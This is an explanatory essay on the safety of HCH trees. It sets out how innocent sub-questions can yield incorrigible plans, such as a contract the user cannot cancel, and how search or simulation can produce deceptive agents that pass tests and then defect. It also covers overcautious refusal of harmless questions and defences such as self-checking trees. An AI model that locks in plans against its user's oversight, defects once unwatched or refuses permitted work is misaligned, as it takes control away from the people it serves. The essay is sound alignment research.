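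Hugh could give the $100,000 question to three separate subtrees and compare their answers. If the insect theory has spread through one of them by chance, the other two will probably disagree, and he can look into why. Like a vote among copies, this helps only with errors that arise by chance. If every Hugh finds the theory attractive, all three subtrees will probably accept it. They would also agree if the theory were true, so Hugh can't tell from their agreement whether it is true or just attractive.

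He would learn more by changing the facts, for example by asking one subtree to suppose that a net costs $500. If it still recommends nets, with the same stirring argument, the price of nets had little to do with the original recommendation. This test is harder to apply to a question about values, where it isn't clear which facts ought to change the answer.

Each copy of Hugh in HCH starts fresh, which keeps a mood from building up inside one person over months. But each fresh start also restores the same inclinations, so Hugh tends to return to the same ideas. The conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 all began fresh too, and nearly all of them turned to the same subject.

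Narrow questions and short messages probably help more. A helper who may reply only with a number can't pass on a slogan, and the telephone games suggest that constrained tasks weaken attraction even when the messages are long. But copies who send only numbers also can't send the caveats and reasons that would have kept Hugh from buying the wrong nets. A message long enough to say "only the newer kind works" is also long enough to mention the girl in the village.

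A mixed tree would break up attractors that depend on one person's tastes, though perhaps some more than others. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two ended up on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. If people differ like this, a tree of Hughs and Kims could end up thinking mostly like whichever is more stubborn, whether or not that person is right.

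Finally, some copies could watch for phrases and arguments that keep turning up in branches with no reason to share them. They would easily catch a spiral emoji that appears 2,725 times. They would have more trouble with a recurring argument, since good methods recur too, and they would have to read it to judge it. The watchers are also copies of Hugh, so they would be slow to suspect a phrase like "cost per death prevented", which each would have used himself.

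## Goal-directed computations that arise inside the tree

A phrase like "cost per death prevented" can spread through the tree without planning anything, but copies of Hugh can also carry out, message by message, a calculation that does plan. If that calculation pursues a goal of its own against Hugh's, it is a malign subcomputation, which many alignment researchers call a daemon. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives the example of natural selection, which favours whatever leaves the most offspring but produced people, who often pursue other goals.

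This can happen even if every copy means well. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked how an aligned person could end up with an unaligned AI. Christiano replied, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He thought the same could happen to one well-meaning person who carried out a long enough computation. This is a large concession, because the simple argument for HCH's safety assumes that a system made of aligned agents is aligned. To repair the argument, he would either require more than good intentions from each copy or change how the copies work together.

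### Asking what is best

Suppose the Hugh on level 1 asks a helper, "What does the user want?" He gets a page describing someone who wants to prevent as many deaths from malaria as possible. He gives this page to another helper and asks, "What behaviour is best according to these values?" Christiano uses these two questions, which any sensible person might ask, as an example of how innocent steps can produce incorrigible behaviour.

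The helper with the page doesn't know there is a user. He has a description of some values and a request for the best plan, so he treats it as a puzzle. He notices that the donor might have second thoughts, and that a cancelled order would cost lives. The best plan by the page's standard is a contract that nobody can cancel, signed before the donor reads any criticism of nets. The helper answers honestly, but if his answer reaches the user as "sign the attached contract this week", it will take away the user's power to change his mind, even though no copy wanted that.

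William Saunders wondered whether the trouble arises only when the tree understands the user better while planning than it did while describing his values. The planner might then see that the user would object to the page, which would get in the way of the goals on it, and so have a reason to hide the page from him. Christiano didn't think that improving the tree's model of the user, or making it more equal across the two stages, would fix this. He said that asking what is best by some set of values would never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization.

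He would have Hugh ask, "What should I do, given that this page is my best guess at the user's values?" The difference matters most when the guess may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tree assigns a 70% chance to the user caring most about deaths and a 30% chance to his caring most about schooling. A plan that suits him is worth 100 points, any other plan is worth nothing, and asking him first loses 1 point. Acting on the best guess is then worth 70 points on average, while asking first is worth 99. But a helper whose page mentions only deaths will think that asking just loses a point.

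Wei Dai assumed that the page would include the tree's doubts. Christiano answered that the helper also has to know that the page is supposed to describe *the user's* values. If the page contained only "70% deaths, 30% schooling", the helper wouldn't know whom to ask.

Even small requests need this care. In another of Christiano's examples, a copy who wants to make the user some toast should ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, not just the fastest way. Alternatively, he could ask for the fastest way together with its pros and cons, which the helper should work out while devising the method. Presumably this keeps the helper from wasting effort on a method that turns out not to be corrigible.

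Christiano thought Hugh could probably do all his planning this way, though he wasn't sure, and he expected that getting equally good answers would take a bigger tree. He also didn't know exactly what Hugh should do to stay corrigible. Being sensible won't be enough, because Hugh has to understand which kinds of optimization cause the problem, and he could forget to avoid them at any of more than a billion points in the tree. A paranoid person might conceivably stay corrigible today, but Christiano was mostly counting on progress in theory.

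### Searching for something that works

If Hugh doesn't know how to forecast next year's malaria cases, his copies could write many small programs, test each one on 30 years of records and use the most accurate one. That program might contain an agent that forecasts well because it has worked out that only good forecasters get used, a risk Christiano describes in *Open question*, a post about prediction in general. The agent would keep forecasting well until a false forecast served its goals better.

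In the discussion that followed, Christiano separated two kinds of agent that a search might find. Suppose the copies want a program that plans health spending and score each candidate by how many deaths it would have prevented in the past. An *upstream* agent pursues something that used to lead to fewer deaths, such as handing out as many mosquito nets as possible. It will keep handing out nets where mosquitoes have become resistant and the nets don't work. A *downstream* agent pursues something that a good score leads to, such as staying in use, and prevents deaths only as a means to that.

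Christiano thinks upstream agents are much more likely but much easier to deal with, because testing a program in a wider range of situations should expose them. In this case, testing it in a district with resistant mosquitoes would be enough. A downstream agent has a reason to pass every test and wait for the first chance to misbehave unnoticed. People seem to be closer to the upstream kind. Wei Dai pointed out that evolution gave them a collection of goals that used to help them leave descendants, such as eating tasty food and making friends, rather than the single goal of leaving descendants.

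How worried Hugh should be depends on how long a program the tree can find by search. If each of 1.1 billion copies tests one program, the tree can try every program up to about 30 bits long, which is less than four letters of ordinary computer text. If each copy tests a thousand, the limit rises to 40 bits, or five letters. It is very hard to see how an agent that reasons about its own survival could fit into five letters, unless the programming language already contained most of it. Even the tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents that impressed Rohin Shah could try every program only up to about twelve letters long.

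So a blind search in a ten-level tree looks harmless. But in a guided search, where the copies keep the best programs, vary them and test them again, they can build long programs that no blind search would reach, much as natural selection produced animals. They could also search this way for plans, arguments or procedures.

Hugh could refuse to use anything he doesn't understand, but he would lose most of the benefit of searching, since he searches because he doesn't know how to write the program himself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an imaginary agent, Emmy, with the same difficulty. While solving a problem, Emmy may start up other optimizers, on purpose or by accident. She has to avoid creating intelligent ones, or else keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals.

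### Predicting with other minds

A tree can also come to contain an agent by modelling one. To forecast what a health minister will do, the copies may work through the minister's reasoning in detail, which includes making plans that serve the minister's goals. This needn't be dangerous as long as every copy remembers whose reasoning it is. But a very thorough method of prediction might model minds that nobody meant to include.

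The standard example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that no real computer could run in full. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight

2^(−ℓ)

It then discards the programs that got any of the data wrong and takes a weighted average of the others' predictions. A program 10 bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight.

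Christiano argued that the prior in this method, meaning the weights it starts with, is malign. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve, and some of those beings may want to influence whoever is using the method. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* illustrates this with two universes, Predictoria, where the people making predictions live, and Adversaria. The inhabitants of Adversaria run simulations of Predictoria that match all its data, so that they can change the data when it suits them.

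Suppose, again with invented figures, that it takes 500 bits to describe Predictoria and find the data in it, but 460 bits to describe Adversaria and find the simulated data there. The simulations then get 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as much weight. More data won't help, because both programs make the same predictions until the people of Adversaria decide to make them differ.

In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant explained that malign agents in a prior are "just beliefs about the way the world is". The predictor therefore wouldn't detect an attack. Its model of the world might simply start predicting disaster for nearly every action except one. Another participant suggested that a wise agent would refuse to let simulators influence it, so that they would have no reason to try. The first replied that an agent needs beliefs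 about its situation before it can reason about whom to refuse, and those beliefs come from the same prior.

The argument has weak points. If there are many universes like Adversaria, their inhabitants may want different things, so their influence might cancel out unless they can coordinate or happen to share some goals. A predictor can also learn from false promises, though that may come too late if it has already done something irreversible.

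A third objection is that a theorem limits the total error of this kind of induction, even in a version that a computer could run. If the correct program is 500 bits long, the method can lose at most 500 bits of accuracy over its whole history. A confident mistake, in which the method gave the truth a chance of only one in 1,000, loses about 10 bits, so the theorem allows about 50 such mistakes. An agent inside the method could make just one, on the day Hugh signs the contract, and stay well within the limit.

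In HCH, Hugh doesn't need to use this method, and a ten-level tree couldn't search through programs of 460 bits anyway. Much larger trees might come close if Hugh told his copies to consider every explanation. A copy could also arrive at the idea of Adversaria without running any programs, by asking who might be simulating him and what they would want. He would then be in much the same position as the Hugh who found a valid proof that someone would torture simulations of him.

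### A rocket designed by aliens

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered why modelling a hostile mind would ever be the best way to learn something in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017). She drew on earlier comments by Christiano.

Taylor imagines an agent (the host) that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The host can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens (its advisers) for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a design that works, but the rocket could also carry robots that pursue the aliens' goals once it arrives.

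In the formal version, each design is a string of bits, and designs vary in how successful and how treacherous they are. The host wants a successful rocket without treachery, but cares more about success. For example, it might value an honest rocket that works at 10, a treacherous one that works at 6, and one that fails at 0 (these numbers aren't Taylor's). The aliens want treachery. The host and the aliens each observe certain mathematical facts, the aliens send a message, and the host chooses a design.

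If the host can observe everything the aliens observe, it should ignore their message and pick the best design itself. The aliens then cannot manipulate it.

Things go wrong when the aliens know more than the host. Taylor's example uses a hash function, which scrambles a string so that nobody can predict the result without running the function. In the example, a rocket works if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros, and the first bit of the design shows whether the rocket is treacherous. The aliens observe two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, but the host observes nothing useful.

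The aliens send the treacherous design. The host runs the hash function once, sees the 100 zeros and knows that the rocket will work. To find the honest design by itself, the host would have to try about 10³⁰ strings, so it builds the treacherous one.

The host can read the first bit as easily as the aliens can, so it isn't fooled. It accepts the message because accepting gives it 6 and refusing gives it 0. Taylor assumes that everyone uses causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what the choice will cause. Once the message has arrived, the only effect of refusing it would be to lose the rocket. A host that could commit beforehand to rejecting treacherous designs might get a better offer, if the aliens also had some use for a working rocket.

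Taylor's main conclusion is that the danger depends on the adviser knowing something its host doesn't. This is strange, because the host does all of the adviser's thinking. In an HCH tree, the aliens would exist only as calculations that copies of Hugh had worked through. If the aliens know two designs, both are somewhere in the copies' notes, and Hugh only needs to find them.

An ideal agent might therefore be able to use every fact its own calculations produce, so nothing inside it would know more than it does. Taylor thought this could fail if the most efficient way to learn certain facts were to model minds with different goals, and the agent could not extract those facts directly from the model.

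Less ideal methods, such as logical inductors, already have a version of this problem. A logical inductor estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, place bets. A trader can work out a fact before the market's prices reflect it, and the fact then affects the prices only through that trader's bets. Like the aliens, the trader can choose what to pass on.

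A commenter suggested another case, in which solving a problem exactly takes about 2ⁿ steps, while a shortcut that the agent only partly understands takes about n² steps and has a small, unknown bias. When *n* is 50, the exact method takes about a quadrillion steps and the shortcut about 2,500. The agent might reasonably treat the shortcut like a hostile adviser who has information the agent lacks. Extracting that information might take about as long as solving the problem without the shortcut. Hugh might face the same difficulty with his notes if the honest rocket design is somewhere in a trillion pages of alien arithmetic.

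### A tree that knows what its parts know

As a remedy, Christiano proposes that the tree should be better informed than any simpler computation, which is the same test he set for meta-execution. He calls this property ascription universality, and a tree that had it would know about both rockets.

A malign subcomputation may not answer honestly if Hugh asks what it knows, so the definition in *Towards formalizing universality* allows other ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. We can watch a chess program's moves, assume it wants to win, and work out what it must believe about the value of a pawn. If a program prints 1 for a certain number and would have printed 0 had that number not been prime, we can conclude that it "knows" the number is prime. The tree has to do better than the beliefs we would ascribe to the subcomputation by any reasonable method of this kind.

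Christiano then needs to say what "better informed" means. Let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the tree's, and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the computation. The tree's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two believe,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In words, whatever we learn about the simulated aliens' opinions, we still expect the tree to be right. If the tree thinks a net costs $5 and the aliens seem to believe it costs $10, we should still expect it to cost about $5. If we would sometimes side with the aliens, they know something the tree has missed.

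This standard can be demanding even for a simple program. Suppose a search for a good poker program finds one that uses the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. The tree can test the rule on past hands. If the rule is supposed to work 80% of the time and it worked in 16 hands out of 20, the record favours it over random guessing by about 47 to 1. This evidence is weaker if the search went through many rules, since about six in every 1,000 useless rules would do at least as well by luck. Once the tree accepts the rule, it can draw the same conclusions as the program.

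The task is harder if the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Bob and another player, Alice. The positions of the atoms may imply that Bob is about to bluff, but the tree first has to work out which atoms are Bob. Christiano suggests searching for theories that link the atoms to facts about people and checking whether those theories explain anything else. Nobody has shown that HCH could always do this.

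In 2019 Christiano described how a universal tree might check itself. Before the tree returns an answer, some copies search the record of questions and replies for the best argument that something in it is malign. Other copies decide whether that argument is good enough to reject the answer. The tree runs this check three times and withholds the answer if at least two checks find a problem. If a malign subcomputation contains information about why its plan would work, that information is also available to a universal tree, which can use it to stop the plan.

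Suppose a calculation turns malign by chance one time in a million, and each check is ten times as large and so ten times as likely to go wrong. The chance that at least two of three checks fail, making the majority wrong, is about 3 in 10 billion. Voting is easier here than on the original question, because each check ends in a yes or a no. But this estimate assumes that the checks fail independently. If some text in the record corrupts any Hugh who reads it, all three may fail together. Christiano hoped that a smaller tree, too small to contain the malign process, could still recognise it. Shah, who summarised the proposal, said he didn't understand it that well and would have liked a concrete example of malign optimization arising in a tree whose copies are each secure.

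The definition also depends on who is judging. If we know something that the tree doesn't, the tree can't be universal from our point of view. This is a problem for meta-execution, because if splitting sentences leaves the tree unable to understand French, anyone who speaks French will know things that the tree can't find out. Christiano would judge such a tree from the viewpoint of someone equally restricted. He thinks this viewpoint is probably good enough to keep us safe, but calls the issue subtle.

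### The cost of an immune system

Twelve days after the post about rockets, Taylor published a partial retraction. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017), she argued that even the best possible agents would probably contain some malign subcomputations and have to spend resources controlling them. She pictured an agent as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, which resembles an HCH tree, and each level adds another chance for a goal to become corrupted.

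The need for defences doesn't mean malign subcomputations will win. A subcomputation that took over an agent would face the same threat from its own parts and would need defences too. Taylor compares this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale but can't then find food, and anything that could live as a whale does would also have to control cancer. So unless there are "daemons all the way down", efficient agents must have defences that work.

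The comparison supports a claim about agents that survive competition. It is less reassuring for Hugh, because he isn't picking his tree from a population of trees that have already survived, and his could still fail, just as the first whale with cancer died. One commenter also doubted the claim even for agents that survive competition, since a malign process might accept the risk of being taken over from within if it gained as much, on average, by taking over others.

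The work needed for defence could also compound. Taylor imagines a world that spends 10% more on protecting itself from its nations, while each nation spends 10% more on protecting itself from its cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If every level of a ten-level HCH tree added 10% to the total work of everything below it, the tree would need about 2.6 times as much work, and a 100-level tree would need nearly 14,000 times as much.

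If each copy has ten helpers, doing 14,000 times as much work is about the same as adding four levels to the tree, and a tree with 100 levels could probably give up four to make room for it. An AI company with competitors would find such a slowdown much harder to accept. The bigger uncertainty for ideal HCH is whether 10%, or any other amount, would be enough for a defence that works.

### Whether a tight budget would keep agents out

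Christiano is fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has a problem with malign agents, and he attributes it to "too much compute". If excess compute is the cause, strictly limiting it might prevent the problem. In *Open question*, he posed a simplified version of this idea, asking whether the circuit that solves a problem with the fewest logic gates can contain a malign agent.

He suspected not. An agent that predicts well for its own reasons has to use some gates to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip the decision and just predict. But he couldn't prove this, because the agent's reasoning might be so scrambled that no efficient method could find the part to cut out.

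Commenters found exceptions. If the problem is to predict a hostile opponent, the smallest circuit may have to contain a model of the opponent. If the problem is to write out every step of a program that simulates a person, the circuit will simulate that person too. Christiano agreed that a theorem would have to exclude problems that already contain an agent.

Evan Hubinger gave a more general argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose a circuit must handle a huge variety of tasks, such as learning to classify any set of pictures. The smallest circuit might search for a good program for each task, as machine learning does, instead of storing a separate solution for each. The limit on circuit size keeps the search procedure small, but the programs it finds may be neither small nor safe. If the search finds a deceptive program on even one task, the smallest circuit will run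 it.

Hubinger proved only the last part of this, that if a search behaves deceptively on one task in such a collection, then the smallest circuit for some single combined task also behaves deceptively. He assumed that such a search exists. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. Shah objected that the fastest circuit might have good methods wired in and do no learning at all. Hubinger replied that wiring them in becomes less efficient as the number of tasks grows, and that a general search procedure is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve.

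In 2021 Christiano called the argument a reasonably convincing "no" to his question, but he didn't give up on budgets. If someone found a safe way to search, the circuit's internal searches would have to use it too. A human judge who knew why the safe method was better might reward answers that came from it, and a circuit trained by that judge would then learn to prefer it. In an HCH tree, this would mean teaching Hugh the method before making the recording, so that every copy who runs a search takes the same precautions as the designer.

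### Looking for one in practice

No one has observed a malign subcomputation in a tree of people. Ought's trees were probably too small for one to develop, and nobody ran them to look for one. The argument about simulated aliens rests entirely on thought experiments. The argument about search has a precedent in natural selection, but natural selection took billions of years, and no thoughtful person was inspecting each animal.

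A commenter under Taylor's post on immune systems was more hopeful, arguing that the brain's visual system does an enormous amount of processing and never seems to attempt a takeover, so perhaps well-built minds rarely have this problem. Groups of AI agents, however, have begun doing things that nobody designed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate during a web-search task. But unplanned communication is very different from a separate goal, and those agents were not copies of a careful person.

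The difference between what the user wants and what is best would be much easier to study, because it doesn't require an enormous tree. An experimenter could give two groups of people the same page of values, ask one for the best plan, and use Christiano's wording of the request with the other, then count how many plans in each group made it harder for the user to change his mind. This would take a few dozen people and an afternoon, but nobody seems to have tried it.

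## Whether the ideal is a safe thing to aim at

Every fault in the tree could be real, and Hugh might still be right to use it if whatever he would use instead is worse. People who argue about whether HCH is "safe" often disagree less than they seem to, because they have different claims in mind:

- the tree would try to help Hugh;
- it would avoid catastrophe;
- it would reach judgments that Hugh would endorse;
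- it would do better than the alternatives.

None of these claims guarantees the others. Suppose Hugh asks how to end malaria, and the tree recommends releasing engineered mosquitoes, which then wipe out the insects that pollinate half the world's crops. The result is a catastrophe even though every copy tried to help. A tree that answers every question with "I don't know" avoids catastrophe but helps nobody. Another tree might spend Hugh's money sensibly for years on the basis of a moral theory he would reject if he understood it. Any of these trees could still be better than the adviser he would otherwise have hired.

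### Three ways to read HCH

Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* describes three perspectives on HCH. As a philosophical abstraction, HCH makes the idea of a person's enlightened judgment precise. As an intermediary alignment scheme, it is a system that would arguably be aligned if someone could build it. As a model of computation, it is a way to study what a tree of basic operations can compute, where Hugh is the basic operation and might be modeled as, for example, any program that runs in a reasonable amount of time.

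Using HCH as an abstraction requires showing that Hugh would endorse its judgments, and building it requires showing that it would try to help and wouldn't cause a disaster. Studying it as a model of computation requires none of this. For example, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* points out that HCH can play Go by searching through possible moves. One copy asks ten others about ten moves, each of them asks about ten replies, and a ten-level tree looks nine moves ahead. The tree would play just as well if every Hugh were cruel but good at scoring positions. So proving that HCH can solve hard problems doesn't show that it would try to help.

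### What Christiano defends

Christiano mostly defends the claim that the tree would try to help. In comments on an overview of his research plan, he said the plan is meant to prevent only catastrophic actions that an AI takes on purpose. He treats honest mistakes, like hacking into the user's bank, as a separate problem, and he thinks the risk of them depends on how people use a well-meaning AI. People can make it more competent or keep it away from jobs in which a mistake would be a disaster, as they would with a well-meaning human assistant.

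Christiano is more tentative about whether Hugh would endorse the tree's judgments. He expects that a person who deliberates by writing will end up with somewhat different values from one who deliberates by talking to himself, but he thinks such differences shrink towards nothing as deliberation goes on. If he is right, that would largely answer the worry about idealized advisers with alien values, but nobody has tested this prediction. He also thinks that groups probably depend more than individuals on how they deliberate, and HCH is in some ways more like a group.

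There is also a limit to how wise the tree can become. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared HCH to a network that picks better Go moves the longer it runs. Someone could train a second network to reproduce the result of a long run, then run that one for even longer, and so on. But if the networks are never trained on who won, they can only reach the judgments the first one would eventually have reached on its own. Christiano agreed that HCH can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. The tree would still fail if Hugh couldn't reach such answers however long he thought.

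The FAQ sets a standard weaker than endorsement. Users should expect an assistant to reason in ways they approve of, but not to reach the conclusions they would have reached.

Christiano introduced HCH as the best precise specification he had, while acknowledging that it had "plenty of problems". This is a comparative claim, so a critic would need to offer a better specification to refute it, and finding another problem with HCH isn't enough.

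### A guarded Hugh

Christiano made his hopes conditional on the person at the centre being "suitably prudent and wise". He thought a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could avoid this trade-off.

An ideal tree can easily make up for some of the work lost to excessive caution. Suppose Hugh is so cautious that he refuses one harmless question in five. Each copy then gets help with eight questions instead of ten, and a ten-level tree does about 153 million days of work instead of 1.1 billion, a loss of 86%. Adding an eleventh level would bring the total back up to 1.2 billion.

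This assumes that the refusals are random, but every guarded copy would refuse the same questions about politics, threats and strange moral arguments, so adding levels would never produce an answer.

Guardedness therefore makes the tree more likely to avoid catastrophe, but it leaves unanswered some of the questions Hugh most wanted to ask. It may also make the tree less competitive. If Hugh's competitors use a system that answers everything, he will be tempted to replace his copies with less guarded ones.

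### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The best-known attack on the claim that the tree would try to help is Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky what a large group of well-meaning agents would look like in practice. People would live for a single day, pass each other the phone numbers of other people, and have no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

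The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English sits in a room and answers notes in Chinese by following an enormous rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough to understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside can't, and he uses this against HCH. If a note asks what to order for dinner, the reply won't reflect what the person inside likes to eat. In the same way, Hugh's good intentions can guide only what he understands. If a group can have an understanding that none of its members has, it may also have a goal that none of them has.

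Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor to explain it. Copies who start out knowing only arithmetic and can get only as far as algebra in their one day wouldn't understand the method, even if their tree somehow invented it. Even thoroughly moral copies who were free to break any rule couldn't steer the tree, because they couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

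Christiano accepted, as he did in his exchange with Wei Dai, that aligned agents can make up an unaligned system. He thought systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with agents free of those pressures, combine the agents without introducing new pressures, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up thinking, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. In the discussion that followed, he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier problems, but much less than he had hoped.

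Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that the tree would be bad, since a room full of decent people might just as easily be running a harmless program. But it changes what a defender has to prove. It is no longer enough to vouch for Hugh. Someone has to establish that there is no harmful optimization anywhere in a billion exchanges, and in a plain tree nobody sees more than a few of them. (A tree that knew everything its parts knew could check itself, if anyone could show that such a tree is possible.)

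Another reader denied that Christiano had removed the pressure to go wrong, and pointed out that even ordinary people don't reliably serve their employers. Christiano answered that he had only stated a goal, and that human employees are a bad comparison because their evolutionary history pushes them towards interests of their own. This defends purpose-built AI better than it defends ideal HCH, where every worker is a human with that history. The tree's main protection is that its workers are copies of Hugh, so their selfishness mostly favours Hugh. But a copy could still put itself ahead of the Hugh at the top, for instance if it wants more time to live.

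Yudkowsky also doubts that a willingness to defer can survive great intelligence. He imagines a person raised to defer to aliens who eat babies. This upbringing might work on someone of average ability, but if the person became far more intelligent, their own reasoning would lead them to stop deferring. This objection applies less to ideal HCH than to a trained AI, because no copy ever becomes more intelligent than Hugh, and each copy defers to someone who shares his values.

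### Avoiding catastrophe without perfect judgment

The tree could misjudge what Hugh wants in many small ways without doing anything terrible. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described a thought experiment that tests this idea. If humans did their best to be competent, obedient assistants to an alien species, could they help the aliens with something momentous without causing a disaster?

The commenter was doubtful at first, because the humans might need to know countless details of alien life. The commenter later became more hopeful, because there didn't seem to be many ways to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys a civilization or permanently ruins its future. The humans could probably recognise the dangers in advance about as well as the aliens could. The humans might still manipulate the whole species by accident, but that seemed less worrying. Copies of Hugh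 would have a much easier job, since they already know what he would consider a disaster.

This argument makes Hugh's endorsement less important. Another comment suggested that an assistant could lead to a good outcome even if it never captured human values, by developing the technology to run human minds on computers. Those minds could then solve the safety problem properly, and the assistant could be switched off.

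The weak point is the assumption that catastrophes are easy to recognise. They may be for someone who sees the whole plan, but in the malaria example, one copy studies how to breed the mosquitoes, another studies how crops get pollinated, and perhaps neither knows about the other. Hugh should at least give the finished plan to a fresh subtree and ask only whether it could do lasting harm. Those copies may miss something too, but they may be less invested in the plan because they won't have spent the day trying to make it work.

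### Clever before wise

Wei Dai's most persistent worry is about philosophical competence, roughly the ability to handle philosophical arguments correctly. A tree that works on "social good" will encounter many of these arguments. We can't be confident that it would handle them well unless we know what handling them well means. This is a question for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, and nobody has got very far with it.

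Wei Dai could think of only two forms an answer might take. It might be a set of instructions that people could follow safely, like a detailed design for meta-execution with an explanation of why it works. Or it might be a formal language in which a computer could reason about philosophical problems. Wei Dai wasn't optimistic about either. The instructions would be hard to trust because natural language is imprecise and people have unknown weaknesses. And we are very far from knowing how to make the formal language.

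Mistakes are easier to catch in technology than in philosophy because they have visible consequences. Engineers learn that a rocket is badly designed when it explodes, whereas a bad moral theory can look fine for centuries. Wei Dai concluded that people can push AI much harder on technical problems than on philosophical ones before it goes wrong, so its technical ability may advance faster. Companies would probably also pay more for technical ability.

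The point about companies doesn't apply to ideal HCH, because nobody is selling it, but the rest of the argument does. The tree might discover how to build a terrible weapon long before it could give sound advice about whether to build it.

Rohin Shah was more hopeful. He asked why people and a helpful AI couldn't solve the philosophical problems together later. Wei Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is poor at philosophy won't be much help with it, while technology will keep speeding up. Shah also suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement there than in technology. He thought that over the past few centuries, the good from philosophical progress seems to have outweighed the harm from new technology putting people in situations their values weren't ready for. But he acknowledged that if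 our ancestors' values became corrupted along the way, we have inherited the corrupted values and would call the result progress.

The designer of an HCH tree has one advantage over someone who trains an AI, because the designer can choose a Hugh who is good at philosophy. That may not help much if his skill consists of hunches that are lost when a question is split among his copies. The designer also needs some philosophical skill to recognise a good philosopher.

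Technical and philosophical ability may be more closely connected than Wei Dai's argument suggests. A commenter on Wei Dai (2025), *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, listed what philosophy requires: reasoning precisely, noticing confusion and turning it into useful questions. These skills are useful for almost everything, so a tree that can design a rocket shouldn't be hopeless at philosophy. Wei Dai also warned that it is much easier to make an AI appear more philosophically competent than to make it so. Hugh faces the same danger when he reads ten fluent essays on social good, all written in a style he admires.

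Wei Dai also saw a drawback in settling for an assistant that just does what its user wants. If something corrupts the user's values, such an assistant may have no reason to repair them, whereas an AI that consults idealized humans could potentially undo the damage once it was powerful enough. So if HCH captured Hugh's considered judgment, it could repair his corrupted values, which an obedient tree could not. This would be the most valuable thing HCH could offer, but it depends on the claim that Hugh would endorse its judgments, and there is very little evidence for that.

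### How much depends on Hugh

Hubinger (2020) asks four questions about each proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*: whether people would like an AI that pursued the goal it was trained on, whether training would produce such an AI, whether a leading team could afford the training, and whether the finished system would be good enough to use. HCH comes up under the first question because it is the goal of imitative amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate a person who has the AI's help.

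Hubinger answers that HCH's alignment probably depends heavily on who is in the tree and what policy they follow. Because the tree contains only humans, and the designers control what those humans do, the designers should be able to ensure that all the optimization comes from the humans themselves, not from ideas that compete to spread. Hubinger accepts that the humans might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but thinks there are ways to deal with this. This defence depends on the humans following a suitable policy, which is demanding because Hugh may not know which of his ideas are merely catchy.

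Hugh also has to be capable. Hubinger notes that only the sort of trained person a designer would use needs to be able to break hard tasks into easier ones. Even training won't be enough if some problems need flashes of insight that a tree can't reproduce. Rafael Harth went further, saying it is unclear whether *any* person would make a tree superintelligent at answering questions if each copy had an hour. The answer depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, roughly that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces that others work on separately.

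So Hugh has to be kind, guarded, wise and very good at delegating. An ordinary organisation can hire a different person for each of these qualities, but everyone in the tree is a copy of Hugh, so he needs them all.

Some people think Hugh's character matters much less than this. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought that good intentions only ensure that no copy tries to sabotage the tree. In the commenter's view, the safety comes from people having thought carefully in advance about how the copies should act, and in principle a lookup table could replace Hugh. Another commenter objected that if the copies do as they are told, everything depends on the procedure that combines their work, and making that procedure safe looks as hard as the original problem.

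An experiment could show which of these views is closer to the truth. Someone could write a manual for Hugh's copies, then give it to conscientious people whose values are quite unlike his. If small trees of these people made the same recommendations about nets and schools as trees of people like Hugh, the manual would be mostly determining the recommendations. If the recommendations differed, Hugh's character, including its flaws, would matter a great deal.

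Yudkowsky trusts some people's character enough that he would accept someone giving Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe". He expects that either would hand the keys back later. But this is trust in a whole person who can see what they are doing. He has much less faith in copies that each live for a day, and he isn't sure that a system of such people with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel.

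### Safer than what

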